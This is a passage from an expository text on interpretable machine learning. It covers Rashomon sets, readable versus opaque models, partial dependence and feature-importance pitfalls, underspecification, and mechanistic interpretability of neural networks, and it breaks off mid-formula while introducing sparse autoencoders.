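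They also randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted all the near-optimal trees of limited depth. On average, the number of these trees rose with noise, but they wrote that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets came mostly from experiments, not from tight mathematical bounds.

Rudin was more confident in an August interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She said she and her collaborators had several results showing that simple models perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions when there is noise in the data". In her view, data on loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support a complex model, because noise makes it statistically hard to distinguish simple models from complex ones.

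That difficulty depends on the amount of data as well as the noise. With 100 times as many cases, the standard error in step 2 falls to a tenth, so an analyst can detect much smaller differences between models. The optimal predictor, f*, may be complicated even when outcomes are noisy, and a flexible model can approximate it more closely as the data grow. The argument is therefore stronger for a hospital with 2,000 records than for a bank with 20 million.

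It also leaves open how much accuracy people should be willing to give up, which ε measures. In the earlier pneumonia example, for every 1,000 patients who needed urgent care, the tree missed ten more than the network did. With ε = 0.01, an analyst could call the two models about equally good on this measure, though the philosopher Alex John London would object because of those ten patients.

### Noisy and nearly noiseless problems

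Rudin accepts that simple models have limits. In her 2025 essay on Breiman, she distinguished noisy problems, in which the outcome is random given the inputs, from problems in which the inputs determine the outcome. Two defendants with the same record may behave differently after release because one finds a job and the other doesn't, whereas the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair. Neural networks have transformed image recognition and language processing, which are nearly noiseless. She argues that they have brought no such improvement on noisy problems, and that the theory of Rashomon sets explains why.

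Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models he considered were mostly linear regressions and decision trees built one split at a time. She counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including additive models and decision trees optimised as a whole.

The distinction also bears on Rudin's dilemma about explanations. Rudin and colleagues point out that explaining an already chosen model is a noiseless problem, because the outcomes to be predicted are the model's own outputs. A simple explanation of a complicated model will therefore usually be inaccurate, even when a simple model of the original data would work well. TREPAN's tree for gene promoters fits this account, since it matched the correct answers slightly more often than it matched the network.

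Factors other than noise also matter. Rudin and colleagues note that recognising handwritten digits is nearly noiseless, yet almost every method does it well because the digits are easy to tell apart. In the hard cases, the inputs determine the outcome through a complicated function. The Rashomon set can then be very small and may not contain a simple model. Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models but allow exceptions, such as a system that finds lesions in medical images with perfect accuracy, or a task for which nobody knows how to build a readable model.

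Even for images, Rudin hopes to make neural networks partly readable. Her group built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons it displays are part of the calculation. Rudin reported in 2019 that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But people still can't see why the network scores two heads as similar, because ordinary network layers produce the features it compares.

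### How large the gap is in practice

Rudin's group produced much of the evidence above, so comparisons by other researchers are important. Doohan, Kook and Burke's *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) systematically reviewed papers that had tried both kinds of model on real tabular data. It concluded that the difference in performance is modest for many applications and that additive models are especially competitive on smaller datasets, as one would expect if the advantage of complex models depends on having enough data.

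The choice of readable model also affects the result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, the best were formulas found by a search program and explainable boosting machines, which are additive models of the kind Caruana used for pneumonia. For predicting classes, no method was consistently best, and dataset features such as size did little to predict which would do best. An analyst who tries only one readable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The study did not include opaque models, so it doesn't measure that loss. It also found that methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

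*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares readable and opaque models on datasets from the same collection as Billa's. On tasks that involved predicting numbers, the explainable boosting machine had a better average rank than XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Average rank doesn't measure the size of the differences, because a model that loses narrowly on nine datasets and badly on one can have the same average rank as a model that loses narrowly on all ten.

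The main purpose of that work was to learn from foundation models for tables, which are opaque networks trained on many datasets before an analyst applies them to a new one. The researchers used these models to find groups of features that interact, then added terms for those groups to an additive model. The added terms narrowed the gap between readable and opaque models, but they also made the additive model harder to read, because a term that combines three or more features has no simple plot.

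Readable models sometimes score well below opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, which weights every class equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The better of its two readable baselines, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored below XGBoost by 0.015 on two datasets, by 0.028 to 0.042 on three, and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the remaining two.

The largest gap doesn't fit the argument from noise well. XGBoost scored only 0.638 on that dataset, which might suggest very noisy outcomes and a large Rashomon set, but the tree and the regression scored much lower, at 0.448 and 0.224. A low score can mean that the outcome is unpredictable or that the models haven't found the pattern, and an analyst usually can't tell which. The comparison is not decisive against Rudin, because it included neither additive models nor optimised trees. The researchers'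 own method, a neural network designed to have readable features, scored 0.634 on the dataset with the largest gap, but on the dataset with the gap of 0.098 it reduced the gap only to 0.064.

### Readability as a way to improve accuracy

All these comparisons use fixed datasets, whereas people who can read a model may also improve the data. Rudin came to this view while working on New York's power grid from 2007, with records that included repair notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She told Scallan that the repairs her opaque model suggested made no sense, but that engineers could find mistakes in the simple models and the data. After they corrected these, the simple models became much more accurate than the opaque ones.

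This benefit is plausible, and standard benchmarks can't measure it. But the project didn't compare the engineers with a second team that had an opaque model and good explanations. Ribeiro's non-expert volunteers improved a classifier by reading LIME's explanations and choosing which words to delete. A fair test would give both kinds of model to similar teams and measure how many errors in the data each team found.

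Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting opaque models first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match that accuracy with modern readable models. They have also developed programs that list every near-optimal decision tree, so that people can choose among them. One list for the COMPAS data contained 1,365 trees. A hospital could use such a list to look for an accurate pneumonia model that doesn't use asthma as an input, though the model might still learn the same pattern from other features.

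In her 2019 paper, Rudin considers making such comparisons compulsory. A strict rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the mixed evidence better. A lender with data like FICO's would have to report that its opaque model was no more accurate than a readable one, while an organisation whose readable models did far worse could show regulators how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

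## When a model's behaviour tells us about the world, 2019 to 2026

A court or lender that compares readable and opaque models needs to know how the chosen model treats people. Scientists often care about a model only as a way to learn about the world, for example how skill in language is related to skill in mathematics. Breiman believed that the most accurate model would also be the most informative about such relationships, but he argued from examples and had no theory of what a fitted model can reveal. Statisticians and philosophers have since developed parts of such a theory.

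### Models whose parts stand for something

In a traditional scientific model, every part has a counterpart in the world. The two masses and the distance in Newton's formula for gravity, for example, each stand for something an astronomer can measure. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model elementwise representational. Scientists can examine one part of it to draw a conclusion about the corresponding part of the world.

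In Laura's linear model of Portuguese pupils, the slope of 0.77 measures the strength of the association between grades in Portuguese and grades in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The interval is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, such as a straight-line relationship. Her neural network predicts better, but none of its weights represents anything about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a model represents the world only as a whole, so Laura has to treat the network as a single function from records to grades and work out which questions she can answer with it.

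Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, start from the opposite principle, that machine-learning models differ from classical ones only in size. Freiesleben and colleagues partly agree. They accept that there is a continuum, since even physics has parts that are hard to interpret, such as the wave function in quantum mechanics. Their method also works for any model, because it doesn't involve examining the model's parts.

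### What the best possible model could answer

A fitted model approximates the optimal predictor, f*, so we can't expect to learn from it what we couldn't learn from f*. The information in f* depends on the loss. Suppose pupils with a certain record get grades of 0, 10, 11, 12 and 12 in equal proportions, and 10 is a pass.

| Loss | What the optimal predictor returns | Result for these pupils |
|---|---|---|
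| Squared error | The average outcome | 9 |
| Absolute error | The median outcome | 11 |
| Share of wrong classifications | The most probable class | Pass |
| Divergence between predicted and actual probabilities | The probability of every class | 80% pass, 20% fail |

Nobody can recover the 20% risk of failing from the average of 9, or from the prediction "pass". An analyst who cares about that risk has to choose a suitable loss before training. More data won't help if the model is trained with squared error, because its prediction will only get closer to 9.

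### Five steps from a question to an answer

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the world, whereas interpretability researchers usually start with a model and ask what it does. They illustrate their five-step procedure with Laura's network.

1. Formalise the question. Laura wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. She makes this precise by asking for the average mathematics grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade, E[y | xₚ].
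2. Check that f* could answer it. The network uses all the features, so f* gives an average for each complete record. Averaging f* over the pupils with a given Portuguese grade produces what she wants, because E[y | xₚ] = E[f*(x) | xₚ]. She therefore also has to know how the other features vary among those pupils.
3. Design a descriptor. This is a calculation that gives the right answer when applied to f*, and nearly the right answer when applied to a model close to f*. Here it is the average in step 2 with f̂ in place of f*, which is called conditional partial dependence.
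4. Estimate it from the available data. Few pupils share any one grade, so Laura adds six copies of the dataset, with every Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. Her justification is that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. She then averages the network's predictions for everyone with the same grade.
5. Quantify the uncertainty of the result.

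Conditional partial dependence averages predictions over the records that actually have a given feature value, while Friedman's version assigns that value to every record and averages over them all. Suppose the network predicts a mathematics grade of 12 for pupils with a Portuguese grade of 12 who have never failed a course, and 8 for those who have. If 60% of the pupils with that Portuguese grade have never failed, the conditional version gives 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8, or 10.4. If 80% of the whole school has never failed, Friedman's version gives 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8, or 11.2, which is not the average for any actual group of pupils.

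Laura's curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between 8 and 17, but two errors could make it wrong. Suppose pupils with a Portuguese grade of 12 really average 10.9 in mathematics, the network's exact conditional average is 10.6, and Laura's estimate of that average is 10.4. The gap of 0.3 is the model error, which arises because the network is not f*. The gap of 0.2 is the estimation error, which arises because she has a limited number of records to average over. She can reduce the estimation error by running the network on more pupils' records, even if she doesn't know their mathematics grades. To reduce the model error, she needs a better network.

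She can estimate how much the curve varies by repeatedly retraining the model on resampled data and redrawing the curve. The curves stay close together between 8 and 17 but spread widely outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of that spread comes from the model error.

However, this procedure measures only variation. For a confidence interval to cover the model error, the learning algorithm must also be unbiased, meaning that the networks it would produce from all possible training sets average out to f*. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say it can't be tested without knowing f*. It is also doubtful for many algorithms. Analysts often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and the penalty tends to pull predictions towards the average. If every retrained network flattened the curve in the same way, the curves would lie close together and the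 narrow interval around them would miss the true curve.

Laura could have answered this question without a network by averaging the real mathematics grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. They consider their method mainly useful when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or still in the future, so that the model predicts outcomes nobody has measured.

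### The heater's display again

The invented heater shows why the choice of descriptor matters. Its display, x2, always matches its dial, x1, but only turning the dial warms the room. The three formulas in the table predict the records equally well, and each slope is the change for a one-unit increase on the display.

| | 2·x1 (Model A) | x1 + x2 (Model B) | 12·x1 − 10·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 1 | −10 |
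| Conditional partial dependence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Real effect of changing the display | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial dependence varies the display while the dial keeps its recorded values, so it returns each formula's own coefficient for the display. The conditional version averages only over cases that occur. In those cases the dial always matches the display, so when the display shows v, all three formulas give 2·v. Any other optimal predictor would give the same slope, so the slope of 2 is a property of the records and doesn't depend on which optimal model the analyst fitted.

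An auditor checking what a thermostat will do when its display breaks needs the top row. Someone estimating a room's warmth from a photograph of the display needs the middle row. Someone hoping to warm the room by changing the display needs the bottom row, which neither method supplies. Partial dependence gives the right answer for Model A, but the data give no reason to prefer Model A to the others.

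*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same argument among researchers about Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the link between features for almost all purposes, because they think keeping it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on financial risk, prefer to keep it because they think breaking it tests the model on cases that never arise and can give correlated features implausibly large credits. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches, including that an analyst who keeps the link has to build another model of how the features are related.

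Researchers disagree about whether to give a feature credit if the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The rule that preserves correlations between features also gave credit to body mass index, which the model had never received. This would mislead someone trying to change the model's output. But it could alert an auditor that a model depends on a sensitive feature, such as race, through features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues admit that checking the correlations directly would also reveal this.

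Janzing's side is right that the middle row of the heater table does not show a causal effect. But the top row shows only causal effects on the model's output, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that many papers on causality and interpretability concern only such effects.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) makes the distinction explicit by adding a causal model of the features. If the analyst specifies that the dial controls the display, raising the dial by one also raises the display, and both models' predictions rise by 2, as the real temperature does. Ordinary partial dependence on the dial would give 2 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Changing only the display would still raise Model B's prediction by 1, because a causal model of the inputs can't correct a mistake in the fitted function.

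### Predictions outside the data

Features in real data are rarely identical, and the error in an explanation depends on how the model behaves where it has no data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) warned in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation importance and partial dependence can both be highly misleading when a flexible model has correlated features. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy values creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on the model's predictions for them.

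They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features whose true coefficients they knew. Five features had a coefficient of 1, so they were equally important, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was correct when the features were independent. For linear regression, it was correct whether or not the two features were correlated, because a straight line continues in the same direction outside the data.

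A smaller simulation shows where the mistake comes from. The outcome depended only on x1, but x2 was closely correlated with it, so all 200 training points lay near the diagonal of a square. Shuffling x2 creates points in the empty corners, such as x1 = 0.9 with x2 = 0.1. Each tree in the forest predicts the average of some training cases. For a point in a corner, those cases may come from the top of the diagonal, near 0.9, or from the bottom, near 0.1, depending on which feature the tree split on. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore depend on x2, even though x2 has no influence on the outcome. The predictions of 100 neural networks had a different fault, varying much more from one network to another in the corners than along the diagonal. Test error does not reveal either fault, because no test case lies in a corner.

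Hooker and Mentch suggest shuffling a feature only in ways that fit the values of the others, or removing it and retraining the model. These measures don't exaggerate the importance of correlated features, but they reduce it, sometimes to zero. In the heater example, the dial and the display would each have an importance of zero, because either one can replace the other. Shuffling them together, so that they still match, raises the average squared error by 8 in both models. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features in this way, since no score for a single feature measures what the pair contributes.

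In a dataset of hourly bicycle hires, the standard measure ranked temperature as important, but temperature appeared quite unimportant when it was shuffled and the model retrained. Cyclists presumably do care about temperature. However, the dataset also records the season and how warm the air feels, so a retrained model can use those instead. Retraining therefore measures how much any model would lose without temperature, rather than how much this model relies on it.

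The problem persists in newer methods. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, say extrapolation errors affect every non-trivial importance measure based on permutation, including SHAP. Even shuffling only the part of a feature that the others can't predict can create values outside the range of the data. One of their remedies replaces each value with its position on a bell curve, shuffles the unpredictable part on that scale, and converts the result back, so the new values always lie within the observed range. They proved that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are related in a way known as a Gaussian copula. Data that obey a strict rule, such as that nobody finishes school before being born, don't meet that condition, so impossible cases could still occur.

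Another remedy builds on accumulated local effects, which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced to limit extrapolation. The method moves a feature by a small step, averages the change in prediction over cases that already have nearby values, and adds up these averages. This keeps the queries close to real data. For the heater, though, it gives a slope of 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B, just as partial dependence does, because even a small change to the display alone produces a case outside the recorded data.

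### When a curve describes a cause

Under some conditions partial dependence does estimate a real effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl had derived for estimating causes from observational data. If x_S is the feature of interest and x_C stands for all the others, Pearl's formula for the average outcome after someone sets x_S to v is

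E[y | do(x_S = v)] = average over x_C of E[y | x_S = v, x_C]

Partial dependence replaces the expectation on the right with the model's prediction. Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading. The model must predict well, and the analyst needs a suitable plot and enough knowledge of the subject to justify assuming that Pearl's back-door criterion holds. The criterion requires that none of the other features is an effect of x_S, and that together they block every path by which a common cause could link x_S to the outcome.

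Zhao and Hastie used data from 506 areas of Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution causes none of the other recorded features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those features account for every common cause of pollution and prices. Three learning algorithms produced curves that were nearly flat until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where predicted prices dropped. The economists who collected the data had assumed a smooth relationship. Zhao and Hastie did not claim to have refuted that assumption, because an unmeasured common cause could also produce the drop.

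Distance from the city's employment centres shows why the first part of the criterion matters. Houses further out cost more on average, but with the other features held fixed, the model predicts higher prices closer to the centres, at least in the nearest areas. Crime and other features of an area probably depend partly on its location, so holding them fixed removes some of the ways in which distance affects prices. The model's curves therefore estimate the direct effect that remains, while the simple average estimates the total effect.

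In the invented pneumonia figures, partial dependence on asthma gives the direct effect of asthma (+5 percentage points) if the model includes intensive care as a feature, and the total effect (−4.6 points) if it doesn't. This assumes that nothing else confounds the comparison.

Pearl's formula also requires that the relevant combinations of values actually occur, a condition that researchers in causal inference call positivity. In the heater example, the display meets the back-door criterion, because the dial is not an effect of the display and is the only link between the display and the temperature. But the formula then requires the average temperature with the dial at 3 and the display at 5, which no record can supply. Models A and B predict different temperatures for this combination, and only Model A happens to be right.

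Zhao and Hastie warn that these plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. They recommend using the plots to suggest causes that such studies can test. This seems the right use, since people who collect data for prediction seldom record what they would need to check the back-door criterion.

### Identical training, different models

A flaw like the asthma pattern affects every accurate model of the same records. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the other kind of failure, which the heater illustrates. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in small arbitrary choices, usually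 the random seed, and tested them under conditions the training data didn't cover.

In one experiment they trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 and adapted 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The table gives the average accuracy on several sets of images, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
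|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. BiT was more accurate on every set, but its copies still differed, most when the contrast changed.

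Models with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each version's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's judgements. The correlation between a version's associations of occupations with men or women and employment statistics ranged more widely, from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions were only slightly more likely to make such associations, so a developer could avoid the strongest stereotypes without giving up much accuracy. Finding strong stereotypes in one version therefore does not show that the task requires them.

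Readable models have the same problem. Geneticists predict traits with linear scores that add up the contributions of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often almost perfectly correlated, so analysts keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by varying which variants they kept. The scores did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

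Even a model whose every parameter has a meaning can be underspecified. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is how long they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can only determine this difference. If it is 0.2 a day, the data fit β = 0.3 with an infectious period of ten days and β = 1.2 with a period of one day equally well. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Epidemiologists choose between them with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

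This example weakens the contrast between traditional and learned models. The parts of the epidemic model represent real things, but the data don't determine their values. Laura's method is safer because conditional partial dependence uses only cases like those in the data, where equally accurate models must agree closely on average. Her curve could still be wrong for pupils in another country.

Some of the evidence on medical images is less certain. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in their training data, but there were only 287 such photographs. D'Amour and colleagues describe their results on skin type as exploratory. The general finding doesn't depend on these cases. It implies that an analyst who describes one trained network should retrain it several times to see which parts of the description change with the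 seed.

### A range of importance in place of one number

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend this check from a few retrained models to all the good models in a class. They begin with permutation importance as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

MR(f) = (expected loss of f with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss of f)

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance among all the models in the Rashomon set, those whose loss is within ε of a reference model's.

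For the heater, let the dial settings have a variance of 1 and the draughts add noise with a variance of 2. Scrambling the display leaves Model A's loss at 2, so its reliance on the display is 1. Model B's loss rises from 2 to 4, a reliance of 2. The loss of 2·x2, which uses only the display, rises from 2 to 10, a reliance of 5. If the class contains models with coefficients between 0 and 2, and ε is zero, reliance ranges from 1 to 5 for both the display and the dial. These intervals include the true values, which are 5 for the dial and 1 for the display, but an analyst can't tell from them which is which. The analyst can at least see that the data leave the matter open, which wouldn't be clear from Model B's reliance alone.

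The interval is informative about the world only if some good model in the class relies on the feature as much as the real process does. Fisher and colleagues say they hope this is true. A narrow interval can mean that the data determine the feature's importance, or that the analyst chose too narrow a class. Computation is also a limit, because Fisher and colleagues worked out how to calculate the interval for linear models and some more flexible ones, but not for neural networks.

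They also applied the method to COMPAS, the secret program that scores defendants. They used other models to predict COMPAS scores, and assumed that at least one accurate model in the class they considered relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. Unlike ProPublica's regression, this approach doesn't require guessing the exact form of the formula. But a factor that is far from dominant can still change some defendants' scores.

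For the optimal predictor, importance also has an exact connection to causes. Suppose that T records whether a patient received a treatment, that treated and untreated patients with the same features are otherwise comparable, and that every kind of patient sometimes receives the treatment and sometimes doesn't. With squared error and noise of variance σ², Fisher and colleagues proved that

MR(f*) = 1 + (Var(T)/σ²) × Σ [ (average effect)² + variance of the effect ]

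where the sum has one term for treated patients and one for untreated patients, and the variance is between patients with different features. If half the patients receive the treatment, Var(T) is 0.25. Let σ² be 1 and let the treatment lower everyone's blood pressure by 2 units. The importance is then 1 + 0.25 × (4 + 4), or 3. If the treatment instead lowers it by 2 for half the patients and raises it by 2 for the others, the average effect is 0 and the variance is 4, so the importance is again 3. Even when every causal assumption holds, then, an importance score can't show whether a treatment does good. It would also fall to 1 if every patient received the treatment, however well it worked.

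### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Most of these difficulties would remain even if people could read every model perfectly. In 2020 the philosopher Emily Sullivan made a similar point about scientific understanding. She argued that it is limited mainly by link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not by the model's complexity or opacity. As Freiesleben and colleagues summarise her view, people can learn about the world with a machine-learning model as long as they can assess that connection.

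Sullivan compared neural networks with Thomas Schelling's simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. People can learn from Schelling's model without knowing how a programmer implemented it, as long as real neighbourhoods work in a similar way. She thought a network for recognising skin cancer could support understanding because doctors already had good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with disease. No comparable evidence connected people's faces with their sexual orientation, so the accuracy of a network said to detect it from photographs explained very little.

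Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that the claim depends on what understanding means. In a weak sense, a person understands something about skin cancer if they grasp that a mole's appearance predicts it. Räz and Beisbart accepted that an opaque network can provide this kind of understanding, but thought it a modest achievement. In a stronger sense, understanding means being able to explain why something happens, and they argued that people can't get such explanations from a network they don't understand.

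The heater example supports Sullivan's negative claim, because Models A and B are completely transparent and we still can't tell from them what the display does. The pneumonia study partly supports her critics, because researchers discovered the faulty link between the model and the disease by reading the rules. A person has to know roughly what a model has learned before looking for evidence that the same is true of the world, so opacity can keep link uncertainty high even if the two are different problems.

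AlphaFold is a harder case for both sides. Biologists have compared its predictions with measured protein structures, so the evidence connecting its outputs to real shapes is strong. Beisbart suggests that it might even be said to provide an understanding of protein folding, but leaves the question open. Gambhir and colleagues consider AlphaFold extremely difficult to interpret, but point out that its design uses the known biological fact that parts of a protein which lie close together when it folds tend to have correlated histories of mutation. This partly explains why its predictions succeed. Biologists could find this explanation only by knowing something about how the network works, and it doesn't tell them how a protein moves into its final shape.

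## Understanding neural networks from the inside, 2020 to 2026

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, so biologists can check it against one process in nature. A large language model predicts text, which can be about anything. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of writing. The optimal predictor gives the true probability of each possible next token, but hardly anyone uses a language model to learn those probabilities. Developers then deliberately change the model's predicted probabilities by training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The finished function doesn't approximate any single relationship in the world.

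People who study these networks therefore mostly want to know about the network itself, including which calculation produced an answer and what the network would do in a situation nobody has tried. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by examining a network's internal parts and how they interact. Chris Olah, who coined the name, compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the program's code, and its activations, the values its internal units take for a particular input, to the program's memory.

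Freiesleben and colleagues concluded that a network's parts don't individually represent the world. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed even if they are right, because it only requires the parts to have identifiable roles in the network's calculation. But no programmer designed those roles, so people might not be able to recognise them.

### How one network detects cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks in small pieces, as early biologists studied cells under a microscope. They searched InceptionV1, an image classifier, for features, meaning properties of an image that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a feature is an input variable.) They then traced the weights between features. A circuit is a group of connected features that performs a recognisable task.

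One circuit in an image-recognition network detects cars. It ends in a single internal unit, usually called a neuron, which responds to a patch of the image. Its main inputs are neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows raise the car neuron's activation at the top of the patch and lower it at the bottom, while wheels raise it at the bottom and lower it at the top.

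A simplified version with invented weights shows how this works. It leaves out car bodies and adds up these numbers:

| | At the top of the patch | At the bottom of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

The neuron subtracts 3 from the total and returns zero if the result is negative. A car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the activation is 2 + 2 − 3, or 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3, which becomes zero. A house with windows at the top and no wheels gives 2 − 3, which also becomes zero.

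A saliency map of a photograph might show that the wheels mattered, but not that they count in favour of a car only when they are at the bottom. Researchers can also test predictions based on the circuit. For example, switching off the wheel neuron should stop the car neuron from activating, even though the photograph still contains wheels.

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes several experiments of this kind. One group switched off neurons in a network that generates images, and trees or windows disappeared from the pictures. Another removed features from a game-playing program, which then ignored one type of enemy but kept its other skills. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the original. This is an especially demanding test, because a replacement based on a badly mistaken account of how the original part works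 probably wouldn't work.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the same approach to a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the researchers' account, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital, so the model is not simply recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. They tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento", as their account predicted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a similar task through individual neurons and found small groups that performed single steps, such as getting from a city to its state.

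Understanding a network in this sense means having a causal account of its computation that predicts what interventions will do. If h is an internal quantity, such as the strength of the Texas features, a researcher can run the network on an input x while forcing h to take the value v. The account is good if it correctly predicts

f(x, with h set to v)

for values and inputs that the researcher did not use to develop it.

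This standard rules out parts that carry information without affecting the output. An internal neuron might track Texas perfectly without influencing any answer, just as the heater's display tracks the dial without warming the room. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

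Researchers can test causes inside a network far more easily than causes in the world, because anyone with access to a network can change one neuron and rerun the network many times. But a successful test only teaches them about the model. If Claude had learned the wrong capital for California, the same experiment would have produced the wrong city and still supported the same account of how the model finds capitals.

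Interventions can also mislead. Forcing a value may put the network into a state that never occurs normally. When researchers switch off one part, another may compensate, so a lack of effect doesn't prove that the part was unused. An explanation that works for one sentence may not work for others. The Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

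### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

Many neurons in InceptionV1 were polysemantic, meaning they had no single clear role. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found a possible reason in the connections from another neuron, which detected cars. Its strongest connections led to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, rather than to another car detector as they had expected.

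They suggested that the network used the same neurons for cars and dogs to save space. It could do this because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a picture, and later layers could distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity. This arrangement, called superposition, would let a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has to represent cars, dogs and boats with two neurons. It could assign cars the values (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87) and boats (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. If several are present, their values add up. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's current value by the concept's value for that neuron, adds the two products, and treats a negative result as zero.

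| In the picture | Values of the two neurons | Car reading | Dog reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car, dog and boat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one concept at a time, weakens with two and fails with three, so it suits concepts that rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons can hold far more directions than neurons, with hardly any interference between them. But someone looking at the second neuron alone would see its activation rise for dogs and fall for boats, and would learn little about how the network represents either.

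### Separating the concepts

If networks use superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the features. The usual tool from 2023 was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

z = max(0, W·a + b)

â = D·z + c

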